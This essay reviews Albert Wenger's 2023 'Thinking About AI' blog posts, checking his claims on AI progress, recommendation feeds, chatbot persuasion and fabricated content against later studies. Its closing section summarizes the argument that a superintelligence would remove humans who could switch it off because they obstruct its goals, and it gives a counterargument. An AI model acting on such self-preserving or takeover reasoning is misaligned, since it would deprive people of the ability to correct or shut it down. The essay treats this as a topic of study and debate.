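# Albert Wenger's "Thinking About AI" posts (2023)

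## The author and the first post: how AI reached its level of March 2023

"Thinking About AI" is a series of four posts that the venture capitalist Albert Wenger published on his blog, Continuations, in late March and April 2023. The first, also titled *Thinking About AI*, explains how artificial intelligence became as capable as it was that spring. The second covers harms to society, the third the risk that people can no longer tell what is real, and the fourth the chance that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, wipes out humanity. Wenger numbered both of the last two "Part 3", as the list on his firm's website shows, so it is simpler to count the posts as first to fourth.

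Wenger started the series on 25 March 2023, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. According to InsideHook's *GPT-4 Is Acing Almost Every Higher-Learning Exam* (2023), the model earned top marks on simulated bar exams and on admission tests for American law and graduate schools. An open letter calling for a moratorium on larger models appeared during the same weeks.

### Wenger and *The World After Capital*

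Wenger grew up in Germany and began writing software for companies as a teenager. He studied economics and computer science at Harvard, wrote a doctoral dissertation at MIT on how information technology changes the way companies are organized, and co-founded an early internet healthcare business. As an investor he backed Etsy, MongoDB and Twilio, according to the *Preface* to his book *The World After Capital*. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2022) introduces him as managing partner of Union Square Ventures (USV), a venture capital firm. He was still a partner there when Johnathan Bi interviewed him in November 2025.

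The posts draw on the book throughout. Its thesis is that humanity now has enough physical capital to meet everyone's basic needs and that attention is the scarce resource. *Attention Is Scarce*, the third part of the book, defines this scarcity as people having too little attention available to meet their needs, including the need for meaning. In a later restatement, Wenger writes that much of people's attention is stuck in the "job loop" of work and consumption. He thinks markets cannot fix this because no price can exist for attention to the problems that matter most for survival, such as climate change.

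Wenger argues that attention should go to the knowledge loop, in which someone learns something, uses it to create something new and shares the result, and others learn from that. He counts science, philosophy, art and music as knowledge if someone has recorded them in a form that others can use at another place and time. He also bases his ethics on knowledge. In his view, it makes humans human and gives them their power, and from that he derives a humanism whose values include critical inquiry and responsibility for other species.

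If the ability to create and use knowledge is what makes someone human, then a machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI) is human too, an odd consequence that he accepts. He calls such machines "neohumans" in the book's *Conclusion* and thinks they would clearly have human rights. In *Preparing for Superintelligence*, an earlier blog post, he asks what a superintelligence would learn about human values by watching how people treat animals and one another.

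Wenger has a financial interest in AI. In the first post he discloses that USV has invested in Viam, which makes an operating system for robots, and in Brilliant, which advertises on the YouTube channel of the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. He recommends one of Hossenfelder's videos and discloses that he supports the channel through Patreon. He had stated a wider interest years earlier in *A Personal Learning Agenda for 2013*, where he expected machine learning to be "at the heart of some exciting investment opportunities". An investor in AI gains when readers find AI extraordinary, so his account of its progress needs checking against other evidence, though his warnings serve that interest less obviously.

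### His view of AI before 2023

In the first post, Wenger writes that he coded early versions of AI and has followed the field closely ever since. But in the 2013 agenda he called his knowledge of machine learning and AI "woefully outdated", and he bought a textbook to catch up.

Two years later, in *Machine Intelligence Progress is Accelerating* (February 2015), Wenger was impressed but did not "(yet)" worry about machines subjugating humans. His main example was the driverless car. In 2004, the best vehicle in a desert race organized by the American defence research agency DARPA managed barely eight miles; by 2012, Google's cars had covered several hundred thousand miles on public roads. Wenger argued that a specialized machine can disrupt a job by beating people at that job, even if no single machine beats them at everything, and he wanted policies such as a basic income ready in time.

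In an undated set of questions and answers on AGI, written after OpenAI's founding in December 2015, Wenger said "we have no idea" how far away AGI is, because the step to universality is often sudden. Writing systems used pictograms for thousands of years, until one small change, letters without meanings of their own, produced alphabets that can express anything. Early computing machines could carry out only a few fixed calculations until engineers added a readable and writable tape, which made them universal. AGI might also arrive suddenly after a long wait, through something that looks simple. He also had "no idea" whether it would be bad for humans, though he thought the problem worth attention.

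By March 2023, Wenger placed the world "at the threshold" of AGI, though he added that it may take "a bit longer". His older argument makes it hard to know how close AGI is. If the last step is small and nobody recognizes it beforehand, impressive progress looks much the same one step from AGI as ten steps away.

### The charge of moving the goal posts

Wenger opens the first post by accusing people who still dismiss the new systems as a "parlor trick" or a "statistical parrot" of moving the goal posts out of the stadium and into "a far away city". He says critics did the same when networks learned to read handwriting and recognize faces, answering that these had never been examples of intelligence. Wenger calls it artificial intelligence when a machine can do a task that only humans could do before.

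People do tend to stop counting a skill as intelligence once machines have it. A 2024 blog post, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, recalls that few people in 1974 would have thought it possible to play chess without intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, people called chess "just a game", and after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they dismissed that win as a trick.

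Wenger's test is too loose. By that standard, a pocket calculator that can do long division is artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot" in 2021, points out that it is unclear whether a system counts as AI if it can do something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything that people can. Wenger concedes in the post that nobody has a good definition of intelligence, and he blames this for the moving goalposts. But enthusiasts can also exploit the lack of a definition. In October 2023, Bender and Hanna accused a Google vice president, in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, of moving the goalposts in order to declare that AGI had arrived.

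The accusation of moving the goal posts doesn't apply to the best-known critics. Rightly or wrongly, Bender has maintained since 2021 that fluent output does not demonstrate understanding, however good the output gets.

### What a perceptron cannot compute

Wenger's history of neural networks starts with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described the brain cell as a logical switch that is either on or off. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron could also learn. It gave each connection a "weight", a number for how much that input counts, and adjusted the weights according to whether its predictions were right, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* explains. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that simple networks of this kind cannot compute certain functions. Wenger mentions XOR ("exclusive or") as an example but doesn't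 work through it.

XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and yields 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single-layer perceptron multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it has to meet four conditions at once:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
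| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than zero. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all four, and training cannot find one.

A layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit in this layer switches on when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0 (at least one input is 1) and another when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0 (both are). The output unit subtracts the second from the first and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5, so it computes XOR. Finding such weights automatically was difficult, because it is unclear from an error at the output which earlier weights caused it. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made influential in a 1986 paper, works backwards from the error to calculate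 how much each weight contributed.

Wenger tells this as a story of naysayers whom bigger networks eventually proved wrong, while Hinton kept going. XOR fits that story badly, because Minsky and Papert's result is a theorem and still holds. Researchers got around it by arranging the units differently and finding a way to train them. The naysayers may not deserve the blame for the first "AI winter" either. Quanta Magazine attributes the neglect of the perceptron to weak computers and a lack of funding, while Bender traces the loss of funding to researchers who promised too much and to two official reports of disappointing results, in 1966 and 1973.

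Wenger's claim about cheaper computation is better supported. Neural networks reached three layers only in the 1990s, and dozens or hundreds in the 2010s, once computer scientists had learned to run many calculations at the same time. His Apple II had 64 kilobytes of memory with its extension card. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), and storing them at two bytes each takes about five million times as much memory as his Apple II had.

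### The argument from size

The main argument of the first post compares neural networks with human brains. Wenger writes that a human Go player can use only a tiny part of the brain for the game, while the rest interferes with unrelated thoughts, such as whether the stove is still on. A network that only plays Go therefore needs to match only that small part. Once networks were large enough, one of them beat the best human player, with moves that people would have called creative in a human. The biggest models of 2023 were very good at language despite being much smaller than a brain, and Wenger infers that people also use only a fraction of their neurons for most conversation.

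On Wenger's account, the networks learn structure. Most strings of letters mean nothing, and the meaningful ones form a tiny, highly ordered subset. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which would leave about 10³⁰ plausible strings. A larger and better-trained network captures more of the regularities that distinguish meaningful strings from the rest, and Wenger thinks the brain does the same.

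Wenger was right that the models were smaller than the brain. The brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine. GPT-3 has twice as many parameters as the brain has neurons, but most parameters represent the strength of one connection, so it is fairer to compare them with the brain's connections. The brain has about 570 connections for every parameter in GPT-3. The nearest thing to neurons in GPT-3 are the units in its feed-forward layers. It has about 4.7 million of these, or one for every 18,000 neurons in the brain. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4.

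Even comparing the number of connections overstates how close artificial networks come to the brain. Real neurons send signals of varying strength and timing, respond to dozens of chemicals and change from second to second. It takes an artificial network of five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single real neuron.

Something besides size must help explain why GPT-3 could handle language. If Wenger's explanation were complete, and GPT-3 handled language because it had as many connections as the brain devotes to it, language would occupy less than 0.2% of the brain's connections. The regions that neuroscientists assign to language, spread over the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, look much larger than that.

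Part of AI's advance came from data. Developers train models on more words than anyone could read in a lifetime. In his questions and answers, Wenger had credited the advance to "faster computation and a lot more data", and in 2013 he had also included better algorithms. The first post mentions algorithms and training briefly, but its argument rests mainly on size. A result from 2022 was already evidence against that emphasis. Researchers at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla performed better with about the same amount of computation.

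A language model gets most of its ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. Training then uses backpropagation to adjust all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over an enormous amount of text.

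The product, a "base model", continues text well but answers questions badly. Later stages of training improve its answers, and the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The improvement is large and has little to do with the model's size. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan calls base models "lousy conversationalists" and notes that the public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by the fine-tuned version that OpenAI released as ChatGPT.

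### Whether the models understand

Wenger expects the final objection from people who keep moving the goalposts to be that the models may produce good language but don't understand it. He asks, "But is that really true?" and refers readers to Hossenfelder's video. A little later he gives his own brief answer, that the structure a network uncovers from language "is the model", by which he means a model of the subject the language is about.

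Bender denies this in a section titled "AI is a parlor trick". People make sense of words by imagining a mind behind them and asking what it meant to convey. They do so by reflex, even with text from ELIZA, a 1966 program that used a few fixed rules to turn a user's statements into questions. Bender argues that today's chatbots, though far more complex, still manipulate only the form of language, and that users supply the meaning.

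That accounts well for why people overrate chatbots but less well for what the models can do. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models descriptions of invented languages with rare or unattested features, but no example outputs. Familiar word patterns often pointed to the wrong answer, so a model that relied on them alone should have failed. The researchers tested each model 50 times on each rule. Performance varied widely, but every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. They conclude that the strong version of the parrot hypothesis is false, but they do not claim that the models have human-like understanding.

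Wenger's stronger idea, that structure in language amounts to a model of the world, has mixed support. Studies reviewed in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that models internally represent board positions in games and geographical coordinates. Others found that models lose track of a situation over several steps, or fail when researchers slightly change the situation's structure. A network can evidently build a partial model of the world from text but fail to keep it consistent.

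Neuroscience raises a more awkward problem for him. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain's core language system understands language only shallowly. It responds just as strongly to well-formed nonsense as to plausible sentences, and severe damage to it can leave a person's grasp of concepts intact. They argue that deep understanding requires the brain to export information from this system to other regions, which model minds, objects and places. There is good direct evidence of this for reasoning about other people's thoughts, but little for other kinds of understanding.

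This partly helps Wenger, because a specialized part of the brain does handle language, and Casto and colleagues allow that shallow processing may suffice for pleasantries with a receptionist. But it also puts two of his claims in conflict. If a language model needs to match only the part of the brain that handles language, it matches a part that, in the words of Casto and colleagues, "only knows how people talk about" things. To understand, the model has to do more than that part does. It may well do so. Casto and colleagues take the small GPT-2 of 2019 as their clearest case of shallow understanding, and they cite evidence that larger models trained only on text can develop separate specializations for language and for other kinds of thought. Wenger didn't make this argument, which is better than his argument from brain fractions.

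### Caplan's exam

As evidence of what AI could do, Wenger cites Bryan Caplan, an economist who had been sceptical of it. ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan had publicly bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. The cut-off for an A was 60, and the score would have been the fourth highest in the class.

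The marks for individual questions are more informative. GPT-4 got 10 out of 10 twice, both times for reporting what an economist on the reading list had argued. It got 3 for a question on licensing car mechanics, where it failed to apply basic supply and demand, and 4 for one on imperfect credit markets. It began both of these answers with "False" when the correct answer was "True". A reader of Caplan's blog objected that a model forced to give its verdict first can't reason before answering, and suggested asking for the considerations first.

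Caplan first suspected that the old exam had leaked into the training data. On 3 April 2023 he published a second test, using a newly written midterm, and GPT-4 again earned an A, with 74 out of 90. But an economics teacher at the University of Rochester gave GPT-4 nine questions from recent finals and, in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, scored its answers 4 out of 90. The older ChatGPT had scored zero. Wenger's statement that AI was starting to exceed "many humans" in such fields was fair in March 2023, but GPT-4's results depended a good deal on who had set the exam.

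### The forecasts in late 2026

Wenger predicted that AI would first outperform people where language and flat images are enough to build a good model of the subject. AI was still weak where the model requires more, such as an understanding of three-dimensional shapes, but he expected it to improve there at "a breathtaking pace". He expected AI to take longest to outperform people in fields that require work done by hand.

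Mathematics, which people do almost entirely in symbols, supports the first part more strongly than anything in the post. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. These results also bear on the dispute about parrots, since no model could have copied the solution to an open problem from its training text.

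AI has also improved quickly at paid computer work, though from almost nothing. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and none of them involved physical work. In his questions and answers, Wenger had defined AGI as the ability to do anything a human can do, including advancing science. AI has met the part about science, but it had not met the rest by November 2026, more than three and a half years after Wenger saw it at the threshold of AGI.

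The evidence for three dimensions is good but narrower. Claude Fable 5 led on spatial reasoning, among other tests, when it was released in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Driverless cars, Wenger's favourite example in 2013 and 2015, are a harder test because they act on what they perceive. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the successor to Google's project, gives more than half a million rides a week, and that by Waymo's own analysis its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The progress in the fourteen years since 2012, when Google's cars had driven several hundred thousand miles, is impressive but not quite breathtaking.

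Manual work has visibly changed the least, and Wenger's firm is looking there for what comes next. One of his recent posts for USV, "Generalist", is named after a company that develops AI for robots. The post begins with the hoe, the plough and the tractor. It is good evidence of where an investor sees work still to automate, but rather weak evidence of what robots can do today.

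## The second and third posts: social harms, fabricated content, and more AI as the remedy

Wenger published the second post on Continuations on 26 March 2023, the day after the post in which he explained how AI became so capable. In it he divides the dangers of AI into two kinds. Existential risk is the danger that AI kills all or nearly all people, and structural risk is the danger that it makes existing problems worse, such as inequality of wealth and power. He discusses structural risk first, then turns to fabricated content in the third post. He recommends much the same remedy for both, which is more AI under the control of more people.

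### Two meanings of structural risk

Wenger's main example is YouTube's recommendation algorithm. YouTube earns most of its money from advertisements, so the algorithm, as far as outsiders know, picks whatever keeps people watching. He expects it to favor videos with an emotional hook over videos that require thought, to keep showing viewers the same point of view, and to bring more viewers to videos that already have an audience. If companies put models everywhere, the same problems could appear everywhere, a concern he calls "completely legitimate".

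The term structural risk already had another meaning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and so looked only at the last person or machine in the chain of events. They wanted to know how AI changes the situation in which people and states act. If AI made it possible to track a country's submarines and missiles, that country might strike early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even though no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one. Incentives also shape how companies build AI. Before a self-driving Uber killed someone in 2018, engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake because they feared that braking too readily would make it look bad beside its competitors.

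The two meanings overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopolies and lost jobs among their examples, and YouTube fits their idea well, since any rival funded by advertising would have the same reason to chase attention. But they think people have to change such incentives together, through norms and institutions, because competition often drives the risk. Wenger wants more competitors, which would reduce each company's power and so address his worry about inequality. But it wouldn't relieve the pressure to cut corners and could well add to it. He doesn't discuss this, and promises only to argue later that having many models need not raise existential risk.

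### Whether recommendations change opinions

Wenger had worried about one-sided feeds for years. After a US election, he wrote in *We Must Talk About the Role of Facebook, Twitter in Society* that phenomena such as the "filter bubble" have "massive influence" on how people think and behave. If so, people who get one-sided recommendations should form different opinions from people who get a mixture.

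Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on an imitation of YouTube they built, with 8,883 participants in four experiments. In three of these, each person first saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage. The site then offered four more, drawn from YouTube's real recommendations, and the person picked one, repeating this for up to five videos in total. Some people, chosen at random, got a slanted algorithm that offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the opposite side. The others got two of each. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

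The slanted algorithm changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and had enough participants to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found two shifts, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. This didn't make them more extreme either, according to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from one of the research groups involved.

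Liu and colleagues tested 23 minutes of exposure, not ten years, and cannot rule out that long exposure matters or that a few susceptible people react strongly. The two algorithms also differed by only one video in four. Still, that difference is close to what Wenger proposes, since an assistant that supplies opposing views turns a slanted feed into a balanced one. If the slant barely affects opinions, there is little reason to expect that removing it would change them much. Liu and colleagues cite another experiment, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

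Wenger's claim about engagement looks sounder. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) reports that YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign seemed to follow engagement patterns as well as the institutional standing of a video's creator. Popular videos may also become entrenched, because developers train recommendation systems on viewing habits that earlier recommendations helped form.

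The best evidence for Wenger's remedy comes from X, formerly Twitter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gave 1,256 American users a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing flagged posts down for some people and inserting more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with three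 years or more of change in American partisan hostility, though the confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it may be very small.

So software that stands between a user and a platform can do some good, but this software reduced hostility rather than supplying opposing views. Piccardi and colleagues note that earlier experiments in showing people more from the other side had mixed results, with polarization falling in one and rising in another.

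### The "Opposing View Provider"

To demonstrate, Wenger told ChatGPT that he had just watched a video against universal basic income and asked for videos, with links, that make the case for it. ChatGPT quickly produced a list. He concluded that users can now have their own "Opposing View Provider", which he had wanted for a long time. In an older post, *Opposing View Reader (Update)*, he complained that Twitter kept recommending people similar to those he already followed, and that articles now reached readers one by one, without an editor who might have put a second opinion next to them.

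In his demonstration, Wenger asked ChatGPT for a view he already held, an oddity he doesn't seem to notice. He advocates basic income and, in a TEDxNewYork talk, *BIG and BOT Policy Proposals (Transcript)*, proposed it along with a right to be represented by a bot. An assistant that fetches whatever its user requests can confirm opinions as easily as challenge them, and people are probably more inclined to ask for another view after hearing something they dislike. Wenger also doesn't say whether the links worked, and ChatGPT often invented references at that time.

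If the user sincerely wants the other side, the assistant has to argue for a position, and its accuracy may suffer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. But when told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30%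 of its claims inaccurate.

Someone who asks for an opposing view hasn't asked to be persuaded of it, and a careful assistant could explain the arguments without advocating for them. But a request for the strongest evidence on the other side is worryingly similar to the instruction that lowered GPT-4o's accuracy.

Chatbots also make mistakes when they aren't asked to argue for anything. Before the American midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven of them on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date, including one in ten of ChatGPT's and one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on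 the web. If Anthropic is right, that is a problem for Wenger's proposal, because he wants everyone to have this kind of programmatic access.

Wenger recognizes that people may not bother to look for opposing views. He writes that he will do so less often if he has to go to ChatGPT each time than if he could write a script for it. The experiments support this concern. Even when Liu and colleagues offered a balanced choice, people picked more videos from their own side than if they had chosen at random. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would hold long, demanding political conversations with AI outside a survey. An opposing view provider would probably have to run by default, and whoever sets the default would decide which views count as opposing.

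### Losing the grip on reality

An op-ed in *The New York Times* and a viral AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat prompted the third post on Continuations. The op-ed was almost certainly the one in which Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin warned that AI could enclose people in a Matrix-like world of illusions. Wenger classes the loss of reality as an existential risk because it could lead to a Matrix-style existence or a "global war of all against all". The war fits his definition of existential risk, but the Matrix-style existence does not, because people in it would still be alive.

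He points out that such fakes have a long history. Stalin had people edited out of photographs, and Potemkin, according to legend, put up sham villages to impress Catherine the Great (Wenger mistakenly says they were meant to fool invading Germans). Now anyone can produce a fake at the push of a button, but Wenger isn't particularly concerned, and he gives three reasons.

Wenger thinks manipulators have long found it easy to make content, such as memes, but hard to get millions of people to look at it. One result from the 2025 experiments supports him. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

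In the same experiments, however, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Before chatbots, every such conversation took up a person's time, so this kind of content was scarce after all. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

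Wenger can still reply that the researchers supplied the audience, and that without them somebody would have to get people to start talking. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run the popular ones already have an audience. This makes the loss of reality partly a problem of market power, which is a better argument for Wenger's policy than the one he gives.

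His second reason is that an AI copilot could point out content that appears manipulated. To do that, it has to find either traces that generation leaves in a picture or a mark that the generator added on purpose. The traces change as generators improve, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the mark. As more people control their own models, which Wenger wants, a missing mark becomes weaker evidence that a picture is real. Such a copilot also wouldn't flag an argument made of true but carefully selected facts.

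Finally, Wenger recommends mindfulness, which his book covers in part of a chapter called "Psychological Freedom". Human brains evolved in surroundings where seeing a cat meant there was a cat, so people need practice in not reacting to everything on a screen. He adds that studies show younger people are more sceptical of digital information. Calm probably helps against emotional appeals. It is less clear how calm helps against chatbots, which persuaded people best with apparent facts; in the 2025 experiments, appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. A calm reader still has to look up 22 confident claims to learn which are false. General scepticism also leads people to distrust what is true.

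### Where his conditions stand in 2026

Wenger argues that more AI solves structural problems only if there are many AIs, users control them, and users' own software can reach both these and other systems. He wants regulation to concentrate on preventing a few huge models from gaining great market power. He sees little use in making companies publish their algorithms, because an algorithm reveals little without the data that runs through it, and publishing a neural network's weights amounts to giving the model away. Twitter soon illustrated the first point when it published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023 without the training data or the weights. Wenger leaves out another option for regulators, which is to test what a system does. Liu and colleagues did this for YouTube without needing its code or weights. They collected its recommendations and found that they did not grow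 more extreme from one video to the next.

Models are now plentiful, and anyone can download and run an open-weight one. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. According to The Next Web, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. The Rundown AI reported that Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

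Control is harder to get. At two bytes per parameter, Large 4 needs two terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has, so most people who use such a model will rent it from a company. Use is also much more concentrated than supply. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Wide access also helps manipulators. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model with 8 billion parameters, had a second model pick the most persuasive of its possible replies, and got a chatbot at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

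Wenger was "quite certain" that ChatGPT could do a pretty good job of giving legal advice for free, but he thought the rules on practising law would prevent this and leave the benefit to law firms. The rules have blocked less than he feared, since anyone can ask a general chatbot a legal question and get an answer. They have restricted companies that specifically sell legal help more. In January 2023 DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, after its founder reported threats of prosecution from state bar officials. Two years later the Federal Trade Commission made the company pay $193,000 over its claims for a "robot lawyer", which it had allegedly never tested against a human lawyer. The FTC case was about advertising, so even someone who dislikes lawyers' monopoly can support it.

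The condition Wenger cares about most is the one about users' software. In "Bots for All of Us", a section of his book that he also posted on Continuations, he recalls that the web's basic protocol refers to the browser as a "user agent", because it acts for the person using it. Phone apps took that power away. A driver for both Uber and Lyft, for example, can't have a bot compare their offers and play one company off against the other. Wenger prefers such bots to breaking up large technology companies. He would either require companies to open all their functions to software or remove three legal obstacles: the ban on circumventing copy protection, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law), and terms of service that bind anyone who clicks "I accept". (He is wrong that convictions under the two statutes carry mandatory prison sentences. The statutes set maximum terms.)

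An American appeals court has since weakened one of these obstacles. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who gains access to a computer without permission. The assistant is a tool, and only the shopper's own browser communicates with Amazon, so the court considered the shopper to be the person gaining access. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals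 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

Wenger had asked why it should be a violation to do through software what he may do by hand, and the ruling supports much of his position. But the judges stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and an agent that contacted Amazon from Perplexity's servers might lose. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, the third of Wenger's obstacles, and this is a real threat. Ropes & Gray note that the data company hiQ won against LinkedIn on the anti-hacking law but ended up with a $500,000 judgment against it after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Wenger also wanted platforms to be required to open their functions to software,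 which the ruling does not do.

Comet's assistant also may not fully belong to its user, because it sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity and follows the instructions that come back. Wenger's main safeguard against bots that work against their owners was open source code, which many people could inspect, but shoppers can't inspect what happens on Perplexity's servers.

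## The fourth post: superintelligence, the case against a pause, and two proposals

Wenger ends the third post on Continuations by calling a superintelligence that wipes out humanity "much more worrisome" than the loss of reality. He links the two dangers by saying that such a machine could use fabricated content to achieve its goals. In the fourth post he turns to the threat from superintelligence, which he calls the Terminator scenario. He admits that most people find it absurd and associate it with a fringe that seems "borderline culty".

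### The argument in brief

Wenger summarizes the case made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has blogged about the subject for two decades. On this view, a superintelligence will pursue its own goals, and in many imaginable scenarios humans will hinder those goals more than they help. Once the machine concludes this, it will try to remove them, and they won't be able to stop it because it is so much more intelligent than they are.

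Bostrom argues that humans would be in the way because very different goals require the same means. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to cure a disease both need computers and electricity, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. People use the same resources and can switch the machine off, so they are an obstacle even to a machine that isn't hostile to them.

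AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* disputes the first step. Companies want systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful, but it is unclear whether the kind of goal pursuit the market favors implies a zealous drive to control the universe. An assistant can plan and book a whole journey without having any goal for what happens to the world afterwards. Wenger doesn't address this objection.

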